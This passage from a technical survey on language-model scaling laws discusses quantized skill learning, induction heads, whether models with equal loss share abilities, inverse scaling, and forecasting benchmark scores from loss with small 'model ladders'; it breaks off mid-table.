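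The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the more detailed order of these drops roughly followed subtask frequency. The average loss over all subtasks, however, followed a power law. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this contrast on 64 similar subtasks and found that the fall in the average was 22.6 times broader than the fall on the median subtask.

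The order also depended on difficulty. Minniti and colleagues argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and that the difficulty depends on what the model already knows. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can more easily learn to compute the eighth power. In one experiment, some subtasks used the answer to a simpler "parent" subtask. When the dependent subtasks were only slightly more frequent than their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of them before their parents, apparently by a direct shortcut. Changing the training data can therefore change the order in which a model learns the same abilities.

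Several papers have since derived sudden steps mathematically. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) traces plateaus, abrupt learning and power laws to a single mechanism. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) derives a smooth power law as the sum of many sharp transitions, but its proof requires random Gaussian inputs, a hierarchy of features fixed in advance and training one layer at a time. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds a series of sudden gains, followed by a stage in which the network has found all the features and only refines them. None of these results shows that human language is made of such features.

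### Tokens that need one skill and tokens that need several

Predicting most tokens in real text probably requires more than one skill. Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its loss depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on several.

Another experiment by Minniti and colleagues used tasks that required two skills. The answer to each task was 0 if two counts were both odd, and 1 otherwise. One count was specific to the task, and all 32 tasks shared the other. A network that can do neither count can only learn that the answer is 1 three times out of four, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can do the task-specific count, it can determine the answer half the time and can do no better than chance otherwise, so the loss is 0.5 bits. The loss on one of the tasks paused near 0.5 bits, then collapsed when the network learned the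 shared count. If predicting a token required dozens of skills, its loss would fall in dozens of smaller steps, and even that single token's loss curve would look smooth.

To see which kind of token is more common, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, using seven models from the open Pythia family with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the vocabulary). The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, such as one in a news report on Delhi politics, but on most, such as one in a gardener's complaint about spoiled plums, it improved at several sizes. The tokens also didn't divide into solved and unsolved the way they did in the artificial data. Losses near zero were the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss.

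Michaud and colleagues point out that the sharp drops may partly be noise, because they had only one training run for each model size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites 50 further Pythia runs that went through consistent phases of learning across random seeds. That makes it less likely that the drops are pure chance, although a phase of training is much coarser than a drop in loss on one token.

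They also tried to count the skills. They computed the gradient for each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted almost perfectly. The gradient shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict both. Grouping the tokens by similarity produced many coherent clusters. One contained the next number in numbered lists, and another contained line breaks in text of limited width.

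Cluster sizes should follow the power law for skill frequencies. The average loss of the Pythia models fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.083, so the cluster sizes should fall with an exponent of 1.083. The measured slope was 1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This test is weak because the measurement also fits a different prediction. The 0.083 appears to describe the whole loss, including the irreducible part. Subtracting that part, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, gives an exponent of about a third and a predicted slope of about 1.35, which is also within the uncertainty. The method also treats every token as monogenic, an assumption that its inventors call probably unrealistic.

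Polygenic tokens make the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve can be explained as many small steps. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

### The bump in the loss curve

One sudden improvement during language model training is large enough to see in the average loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 Transformers through training and described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Early in training, the loss curve of every model with more than one layer has a small bump, the only place where the curve doesn't simply get flatter.

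At this point the models develop induction heads, pairs of attention components that continue a repeated pattern. The first component attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token that followed that occurrence. This works even for a name that was not in the training data.

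Olsson and colleagues measured how much the models gained from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Most of this gain appeared during the bump. When they altered the architecture in a way that changed when induction heads could form, the timing of the gain shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the gain. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

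Induction heads visibly affect the average loss because repetition is so common. They help with the repeated rare pairs that Arora and colleagues counted, and also with common pairs and looser patterns. Olsson and colleagues noted that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the same curve.

### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for smaller events of this kind without choosing the skills in advance. They first tracked the loss on each example and grouped examples with similarly shaped curves. Examples that improve at the same moment may depend on the same skill. But a polygenic example, which depends on several skills, belongs with different examples at different moments, and this method would put two skills learned at the same time in one group.

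They therefore split each example's loss as well. A model with 9 million parameters is a point in a 9-million-dimensional space, and training moves the point. The change in an example's loss is approximately the sum of contributions from each direction of movement. Each contribution is the distance moved in that direction multiplied by the slope of the example's loss in that direction. For example, if a training step moves the model by 0.01 along a direction in which the example's loss falls by 3 nats per unit of distance, that direction accounts for 0.03 nats of the improvement. They added a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice, and named the method POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation).

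They chose the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, with each direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. They dropped directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since these mostly reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, they added up each example's contributions over time to get a loss curve for that example, then used a clustering program to group the examples by these curves.

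The first test was a three-layer Transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. There are two obvious kinds of skill here. The model must produce the right digit in each of four positions, and in some positions it must add a 1 carried from the column to the right. The team clustered 5,000 answer digits by four methods:

| What the clustering used | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
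|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 97% | 36% |

Clustering by the unsplit loss largely separated the four digit positions, which the model learned at different times, but it didn't separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't. In random sums, between 45 and 50 per cent of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster with 51 per cent carries is close to chance. After the loss was split, one cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained about three quarters of all carries.

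The comparison slightly favours POLCA, which could take the best cluster from up to 50 directions, whereas the unsplit loss yields only one set of clusters. The split by parameter also had 50 attempts, so its 79 per cent is the fairer baseline. Random directions did better still, at 90 per cent, so much of the success in finding carries comes from splitting the loss at all. But only 3 per cent of the clusters from random directions had a late breakthrough.

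A late, or hidden, breakthrough here means that the loss along a direction accelerated most after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the 36 per cent reflects timing more than suddenness. The plotted curves do show abrupt changes along some directions, but a sudden fall along one direction can coincide with a rise along another, so the loss on the example itself can stay smooth. These breakthroughs are therefore events in the model's parameters, and they don't necessarily mean that the model suddenly got better at carrying.

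The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Clustering by unsplit loss found one simple skill, continuing a noun that the tokenizer had cut into several pieces, and no breakthroughs except very early in training. With POLCA, 22 of the 26 usable directions had at least one cluster that fit a simple grammatical pattern. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss moved one way on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way on similar phrases that were items in a list.

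English has no answer key to check the clusters against, as addition does. A program labelled the clusters by parts of speech, and the team refined the labels by reading the most typical examples, so the search could hardly have found anything but grammar and vocabulary. The method also needs many closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on these two small models, neither of which could solve anything close to a hard problem.

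### Smooth scaling without separate skills

A power law can also arise when every prediction improves gradually. In one influential theory, summarized in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), a network approximates a smooth function by dividing the space of possible inputs into small pieces and fitting each piece roughly. Halving the width of the pieces in a d-dimensional space requires 2^d times as many pieces, so the error falls as a power of model size, with an exponent inversely proportional to d.

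In the essay *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes the power law to the data. Text contains a few patterns that explain a great deal and a huge number that each explain very little. A model learns all of them in parallel, at speeds proportional to their importance, and a larger model learns all of them faster. Millidge calls this a working picture that isn't completely rigorous. It can be proved for linear networks, but its extension to language models is a hypothesis.

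Millidge later suggested that text has this structure because the world is hierarchical. Themes divide into plots, paragraphs and sentences, and each level has many more patterns than the one above. If each pattern is rarer in the same proportion, every level contributes about as much predictive information as the last, and a model always has more to learn. In Millidge's hypothetical example, features of advanced mathematics rank around millionth in ordinary web text. If better data moves them up to around ten-thousandth, a model needs a hundredth of the resources to reach them. The quantization model has a similar implication, since both theories link learning an ability to how often the data requires it.

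Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes the power laws mainly to the design of the network. Liu's formula has three terms above the irreducible loss:

L = L₀ + A/m + B/ℓ + C/t^(1/3)

Here m is the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), ℓ is the number of layers, t is a measure of training time, and L₀, A, B and C are constants.

The width term arises because a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore studied this effect in a toy model. The depth term would follow if the layers mostly do similar work, because averaging ℓ noisy estimates divides the variance of the error by ℓ. The time term comes from the function that turns the model's outputs into probabilities. When the right answer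 is nearly certain, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the model approaches it, and learning slows to a power law even if the data contains no power law.

The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow together, the first two terms both shrink as N^(−1/3), which is close to the exponents others had measured. Liu fitted the formula to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, leaving the exponents free. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 for the amount of data, and the predicted losses were off by 0.4 per cent on average.

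The fit is good, but it doesn't rule out the other theories. Besiroglu and colleagues applied the two-term Hoffmann formula to the same reconstructed data and got a data exponent of 0.366. Since the choice of formula changes the exponent that much, agreement with one third only modestly supports a particular mechanism.

### Which observations would decide it?

The most direct test is to change how often skills occur in the training data. According to the quantization model and Millidge, making rare skills more common should change the scaling law's exponent. Liu predicts that the exponents will stay about the same, as long as the next token is usually easy to guess. Varying width and depth separately would be another test, because in the quantization model only the total number of parameters limits how many skills fit in the network.

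Small models could also help test whether skills are learned whole. If they are, a model too small for a rare skill should do no better on the tokens that need it than a model never trained on those tokens. If features share space, as Liu argues, the small model should learn a blurred version of the skill and do somewhat better. The gradual improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw on most tokens fits Liu's account, but it also fits a mixture of many small skills. The test needs tokens known to depend on one skill, and ordinary text isn't labelled that way.

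For such tokens, the shape of the loss curve during training would be informative. In the simplest linear networks, the error on each pattern decays exponentially from the start. It then takes about 45 times as long to fall from 94 to 6 per cent of its initial value as it took to reach 94 per cent, whereas the S-shaped curves in the table at the start of this section cover the same range in one doubling. But deep linear networks learn each pattern in a rapid transition after a plateau, so a sudden fall wouldn't refute every theory based on gradual patterns. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether the fall is real, and disabling the responsible part of the network, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads, would show whether those tokens share a mechanism.

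The answer could differ between kinds of text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes a single mathematical model of data that, depending on the conditions, produces either separate subtasks with power-law sizes or one dominant smooth structure. The average loss follows a power law in both cases.

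## Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

In principle, two models could have the same average loss but different strengths. To check whether real models do, researchers plot test scores against loss. If models of different sizes fall on one curve, their loss is enough to predict their scores on that test. Separate curves mean that something else about the models also affects their scores.

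### One curve for models of different sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained 31 Transformers from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All of them used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The team tested them in both English and Chinese on six kinds of task: trivia questions, choosing the likely continuation of an event, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

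The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its score on each task against its training loss. On each of the 12 tasks, the points from all three models lay on one curve. A small model late in training scored about the same as a large model early in training if their losses were equal. When they plotted the scores against computation instead, the models followed different curves on most tasks.

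Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training to get the best performance, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not quite a finished model. The other 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, therefore each completed a full learning rate schedule, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores also largely fell on common curves.

The table gives the correlations for the three main models. A rank correlation of −1 means the score always rises when the loss falls, and a linear correlation of −1 means the points lie on a straight line.

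| Task | Rank, English | Rank, Chinese | Linear, English | Linear, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −0.996 | −0.984 | −0.994 | −0.982 |
| Likely continuation | −0.996 | −0.986 | −0.994 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.988 | −0.963 | −0.993 |
| Pronouns | −0.978 | −0.947 | −0.988 | −0.972 |
| Exams | −0.804 | −0.831 | −0.903 | −0.884 |
| Word problems | −0.975 | −0.948 | −0.874 | −0.829 |

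Even with correlations this strong, the experiment can't rule out that two models with the same loss differ by a point or two. With a linear correlation of −0.963, as for English reading comprehension, scores typically fall 27 per cent of their standard deviation away from the best straight line. If that standard deviation were 10 points over the course of training, the typical distance would be 2.7 points, although part of it would come from the bend in the curve. For English trivia, it would be 1.1 points.

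Du and colleagues also looked at models they hadn't trained, including Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. They took the LLaMA models' losses and their scores on six question-answering and common-sense tasks from published charts. Most points followed one trend, but in the first tenth of its training, the largest model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. The team suspected that smoothing in the published charts had distorted the early points, but couldn't check. The Pythia models' scores also followed one curve on each of six tasks when plotted against loss on the Pile.

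The quantization model is one explanation for the shared curves. If models learn skills strictly in order of frequency, the loss determines how many skills a model has, and two models with the same loss have the same skills. The order depends on the training text, so models trained on different text could reach the same loss with different skills. Real models don't learn skills strictly in order of frequency, because a skill's difficulty also affects when they learn it.

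### The threshold at 2.2 nats

Scores on eight of the 12 tasks rose from the start of training. The exceptions were the exams (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and the word problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it). On these four, all three main models stayed at chance level until their loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then their scores climbed. The 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance on them. Three BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden gains also had visible tipping points.

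Researchers had previously called an ability emergent if large models had it and small models didn't. Du and colleagues propose calling it emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss don't. Under this definition, the model size needed for an emergent ability depends on the amount of training data. For example, according to the corrected Hoffmann formula, which describes a different text collection, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 2.8 billion parameters to get below a loss of 2.2 nats, whereas one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs only about 1.5 billion. This would explain why small models trained for longer could later do things that researchers had seen only in large ones.

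Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The first measure, the average probability that the model gave to the right option, also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for each question and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. This score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues show that it can do so without any knowledge of the subject. A model that always gives option A 100 per cent scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, or 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each of the four options 25 per cent scores half that,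 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models reached those only after passing the threshold.

All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the threshold on exams. The question format doesn't seem to explain it either, since the English reading comprehension test also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tests differ in difficulty.

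The evidence is weaker for word problems, which were scored only by whether the final answer was right. As with the four-step problem, the chance of a right final answer can stay near zero while every step improves. The correlations also cast doubt on a sharp threshold. If GSM8K scores had varied at random until the loss fell to 2.2, as MMLU scores apparently did, their rank correlation with loss should have been about as weak as MMLU's −0.804. It was −0.975, which suggests that GSM8K scores were already rising slowly where the curve looks flat.

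The 2.2 threshold applies to one bilingual text mixture and one tokenizer with a 65,000-token vocabulary. Xia and colleagues saw abrupt gains in the OPT models at a similar loss, 2.08 nats, but with different text and a different tokenizer, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Du and colleagues couldn't check the threshold on other models because even the largest Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta hadn't published the necessary curves for LLaMA.

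### What shifts the curve?

Du and colleagues varied only model size and training length. According to Lourie and colleagues, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that models with the same loss have the same abilities even when their training settings, architectures or tokenizers differ, as long as they trained on the same data.

Lourie and colleagues compare model designs at small sizes by loss alone. They assume that a design with a lower loss will also do better on tasks, a relationship they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. They recommend this method only for research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed. They think research on the data itself probably needs other techniques.

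However, architecture does matter for some abilities. Qiao, Xu and colleagues made their Transformers much better at finding items in long inputs by removing the position encoding from some layers, which hardly changed the loss. The correspondence between loss and ability is most plausible for abilities that all the architectures can learn roughly equally well and that are often needed to predict the validation text.

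The link between loss and ability can also fail when the pretraining text changes. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues (2022), who found that, in such cases, a model with low perplexity isn't always good at learning from examples in its prompt.

But not every change to the text matters. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied what developers can do when they run out of new text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on the same text repeated for up to 64 passes, or on fresh text mixed with paraphrases of it. A small language model wrote the paraphrases in four styles, such as lists of frequently asked questions. In the resulting scaling law, the data term B/D^b becomes

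B/(D + ηD′)^b

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the worth of one such token compared with a fresh one. The value of η starts near 1 and falls as training continues on the same material, and it falls faster for larger models. By their fitted constants, a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter can gain no more from repetition than it would from about four times as much additional fresh text.

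On a plot of benchmark results against loss on held-out text, runs with fresh, repeated and paraphrased data all fell on a single curve. The kind of data made no visible difference to results at a given loss, even though a large share of the training text could be in an unusual style. This may be because the paraphrases contained the same information as the originals.

This evidence is weaker than that of Du and colleagues in one respect. The models were too small to solve GSM8K problems or write working code, so Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the reference answers instead, and it's less surprising that one kind of loss follows another. They also plotted averages over several benchmarks, and two models can have the same average but different scores on each benchmark. The same limitation applies to Huang and colleagues (2024), who compared average benchmark scores with how well models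 compress text, which is the loss in other units.

### Abilities that get worse as the loss falls

Some scores fall as training goes on. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They used 12 multiple-choice tasks on which other researchers had already found that larger models do worse, an effect known as inverse scaling. On eight of the 12 tasks, the largest model got worse during training. On five of those eight, the larger the model, the more its score fell as training continued.

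In one of the five, the model has to complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". In ordinary text the next word is almost always "fonder", so learning the saying lowers a model's pretraining loss and makes it more likely to fail the test. Another is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to true statements than to popular misconceptions. Because people write these misconceptions down, a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting them.

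These results show that a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. Models with equal losses could still have equal scores, because the points could all lie on a single curve on which accuracy falls as loss falls. Michaelov and Bergen compared accuracy with model size and training tokens but didn't plot it against loss. A single curve is plausible for TruthfulQA, since more parameters and more tokens both lower the loss, and both went with lower accuracy.

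Scores that have been improving can also start to fall. In one task, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. Larger models and longer training generally helped, but the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. Michaelov and Bergen also discuss a study by McKenzie and colleagues (2023) of models built by Anthropic, in which scores on three other tasks began to fall only in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A trend measured on small models may therefore reverse in larger ones. Both studies used tasks that were known problem cases, so the results don't show how common such reversals are.

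### Equal predictions, different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models whose losses were equal because none of them could improve. The lowest possible loss on real text is unknown, so they used artificial text. One dataset came from a random grammar, another from a process that moves between hidden states and produces a word in each, and a third from an OPT model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Because they knew how each text was generated, they could calculate the true probability of every word, and from that the lowest loss any model could reach.

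Their models, with up to 730 million parameters, learned to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The team then trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal representation of a sentence, meaning the numbers it computes before making its prediction. For the grammar dataset, the classifier had to identify parts of the structure that had produced the sentence. The results for three versions on two such tasks were:

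| Source of the representation | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true word probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The third row represents an imaginary model that stores only the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. A trained network's representation evidently contains useful information that isn't visible in its predictions.

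Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones at nearly equal loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 per cent on the three datasets. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the solution, or how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Even at the lowest possible loss, the model can't predict a batch of text perfectly, so training on it still changes the parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that these random changes gradually move the model towards flatter solutions. The proof assumes a very small learning rate and a smooth, connected set of solutions with the lowest loss. In the experiments, the deliberately harmed model had higher curvature than the ordinary one (19.3 against 8.0) and lower accuracy on a third task (50.2 against 55.7 per cent).

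They also prove a link between flatness and transfer for a toy language of matching brackets. A network can fill in a missing bracket by counting left and right brackets, or by combining many random features to get the right answer. Both methods predict perfectly, but counting is the flatter solution and the only one of the two that also works on sequences where the brackets don't match.

This is consistent with the results of Du and colleagues, who gave their models prompts and scored the answers. Two models that have both reached the lowest possible loss give the same probabilities on text of the kind they trained on, so they would give the same answers to prompts of that kind. The difference between them appears only when someone trains them further or builds a classifier on their representations. But today's large models are still some way from the lowest possible loss on real text, so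 their predictions can differ even when their average losses are equal.

One earlier result that Liu and colleagues cite conflicts with the single curve. Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. Du and colleagues used such examples in most of their tasks but saw no advantage for larger models at equal loss.

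### A gap of 0.017 nats

*Muon Meets Mamba* (Battalov, Kramin and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates. The model was Mamba-2, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Both versions had 130 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. One used AdamW, the usual optimizer, throughout, and the other used the newer Muon for one group of parameters in each layer. The Muon version finished with a loss of 2.885, compared with 2.903 for AdamW.

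The lower loss did not clearly improve results on seven standard tasks. The Muon version did better on four and worse on three, and its average accuracy was 42.0 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for the other version. Battalov and colleagues conclude that, at this size, lower loss does not reliably mean higher task accuracy.

The tests were probably too imprecise to support that conclusion. If the loss on the right answers fell by the same 0.017 nats, their probabilities would rise by a factor of e^0.017, or 1.7 per cent, so an answer with a probability of 40 per cent would rise to 40.7 per cent. The published standard errors on the individual tasks range from 0.5 to 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.7 points. The observed difference of 0.3 points is therefore compatible with both no effect and the expected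 effect.

The loss gap is also uncertain, because the team trained only one model of each kind for this comparison. In shorter runs on another dataset, the AdamW loss had a standard deviation of 0.010 across two random seeds. Muon was ahead in all the shorter runs, though, so its advantage is probably real. The gap was also much larger in those runs, up to 0.116 nats after 1 billion tokens. Comparing those models on downstream tasks would have been a better test, although such weak models might have scored close to chance on several of them.

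The models may really differ on one of the seven tasks, LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, usually from the wider context. The Muon model got 25.5 per cent right and the AdamW model 27.6. Although the Muon model had the lower average loss, its loss on these last words was 0.08 nats higher (a perplexity of 68.5 against 63.3). The accuracy gap is about two and a half standard errors, but with seven tasks there's roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show a gap that large by accident. Only repeated runs could settle whether the Muon model was really worse at this task.

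### Training on whatever lowers the loss fastest

If a lower loss always brought better abilities, a developer could choose training data by how quickly it reduces the loss. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested this on small models for writing programs. They were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, in this case about 180 million out of 293 million. Ordinary Python code always made up 70 per cent of the training text. The other 30 per cent came from three sources:

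- programming instructions with solutions, from a collection called OpenCodeInstruct
- 12 kinds of artificial puzzle based on research papers, such as predicting the output of a tiny program or finding the way through a maze
- 15 simple standard tests used as training data, such as copying or reversing a sequence.

After pretraining, every model got the same short period of further training on OpenCodeInstruct. Rubin then measured pass@20 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

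Some runs used fixed proportions of the three sources. In others, a scheduler called ADO adjusted the data mix during training. ADO fits a scaling law to the recent losses on each kind of data, predicts how far each loss would fall with more training, and gives more weight to the data with the largest predicted fall. One version could only shift weight between tasks within a source, while the other could also change the proportions of the sources.

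| Largest source in the fixed mixture | Fixed mixture | ADO within sources | ADO across sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 18.9% | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| Programming instructions | 20.1% | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| Standard tests | 20.1% | 17.1% | 15.2% |

When ADO could change the proportions, its models trailed the fixed mixtures by 2.4, 11.0 and 4.9 points. In all three runs, it cut the programming instructions to below 5 per cent of the adjustable part within the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. Loss on other data was predicted to fall faster, but training on that data was less useful for writing programs. In two longer runs, ADO began to restore the instructions around step 90,000, so part of the problem was its planning horizon of only 1,000 steps.

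The fixed mixtures show a similar conflict. For 10 of the 12 kinds of puzzle, training on more examples of that kind lowered the loss further. Yet a model trained with only puzzles in the adjustable part of its mixture scored 15.9 per cent, slightly below the 16.5 per cent of a model trained on ordinary Python alone. The best mixture, with one part puzzles to three parts programming instructions, scored 22.6 per cent, so the same puzzles could raise or lower the score depending on what they replaced.

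The gap of 2.4 points is four problems out of 164. For another pair of models that solved the same numbers of problems, 31 and 27, Rubin gives a 95 per cent interval from −1.8 to +6.7 points, so this gap could easily be chance. The gap of 11.0 points, or 18 problems, is much harder to dismiss as chance. But the later training used the same programming instructions that ADO had removed, so the models trained on fixed mixtures got extra practice on that material. Rubin also didn't compare models with the same overall loss, so the experiment doesn't show that models with equal loss have different abilities. It does show that choosing data because its loss falls fast can be a poor way to gain a particular ability.

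### What has to match besides the loss?

The training text probably matters most. Du and colleagues used the same mixture for all their models, and Qin and colleagues drew their paraphrases from the same documents as the fresh text. Companies rarely train on the same text, so even if two companies' models had the same loss on a common validation set, we would have little reason to expect them to be equally good at programming or mathematics.

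Whether models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities depends on the ability and how researchers measure it. Such models get nearly equal scores on many short, prompted tests. Equal loss is a less reliable sign that they will be equally good at finding items in long inputs, where a small change in architecture can have a large effect, or that they will gain equally from further training.

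Much of the evidence on both sides comes from small models. The models studied by Battalov, Rubin, Qin, Liu and their colleagues all had fewer than a billion parameters. Models of that size score close to chance on many hard tests, so equal scores on those tests would be weak evidence of equal ability. Of these teams, only Du and colleagues followed models of several sizes from chance level to real success on exams and word problems. The case for a single curve on hard reasoning therefore depends mainly on their three main models, all ordinary Transformers trained on the same text.

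## Can a benchmark score be forecast from the loss?

If models trained on the same text get the same benchmark score whenever they have the same loss, a developer could forecast a model's score before paying to train it. The developer would use a scaling law to predict the model's loss, then use results from smaller models to estimate the score at that loss.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a forecast of the model's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, and the result was close. But the forecast covered only problems that the smaller models solved often enough to have a measurable pass rate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, count it among the early attempts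 to predict a score directly from model size, data or computation. Because that relationship is often noisy, later forecasts usually predict a loss first, then use it to predict the score.

### Model ladders

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same mix of text. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a separate model of each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for the two large models.

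The tests were multiple-choice. The evaluator attached each option to the question separately and took the option with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. The task loss is the loss on the correct option, in bits per byte, averaged over all questions.

The first step of the forecast fits the Hoffmann formula to the task loss. For the MMLU exam questions, the fit was

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

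where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second step converts the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

At high loss, the fraction is close to 0.74 and accuracy is close to 26 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. Accuracy rises fastest around a loss of 0.62 and flattens as it nears 100 per cent. Bhagia and colleagues fitted one such curve per task to about 1,400 checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because the small models were too weak to show where the curve ends.

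Putting four models through both formulas gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.475 | 0.502 | 1.427 | 27.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.306 | 0.183 | 0.939 | 39.0% |
| 7 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.208 | 0.095 | 0.753 | 51.5% |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.719 | 54.3% |

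The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 49 per cent, and the team's own forecast missed by only 0.6 points. The forecast in the table is further off because the published constants have just two decimal places. A change of 0.005 in the exponent 0.23 moves the forecast for this model by about two points, so an accurate forecast needs very precise constants.

The team made the same forecasts with the loss on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, in place of the task loss. The errors, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

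| Task | Questions | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | Web loss, 7B | Web loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
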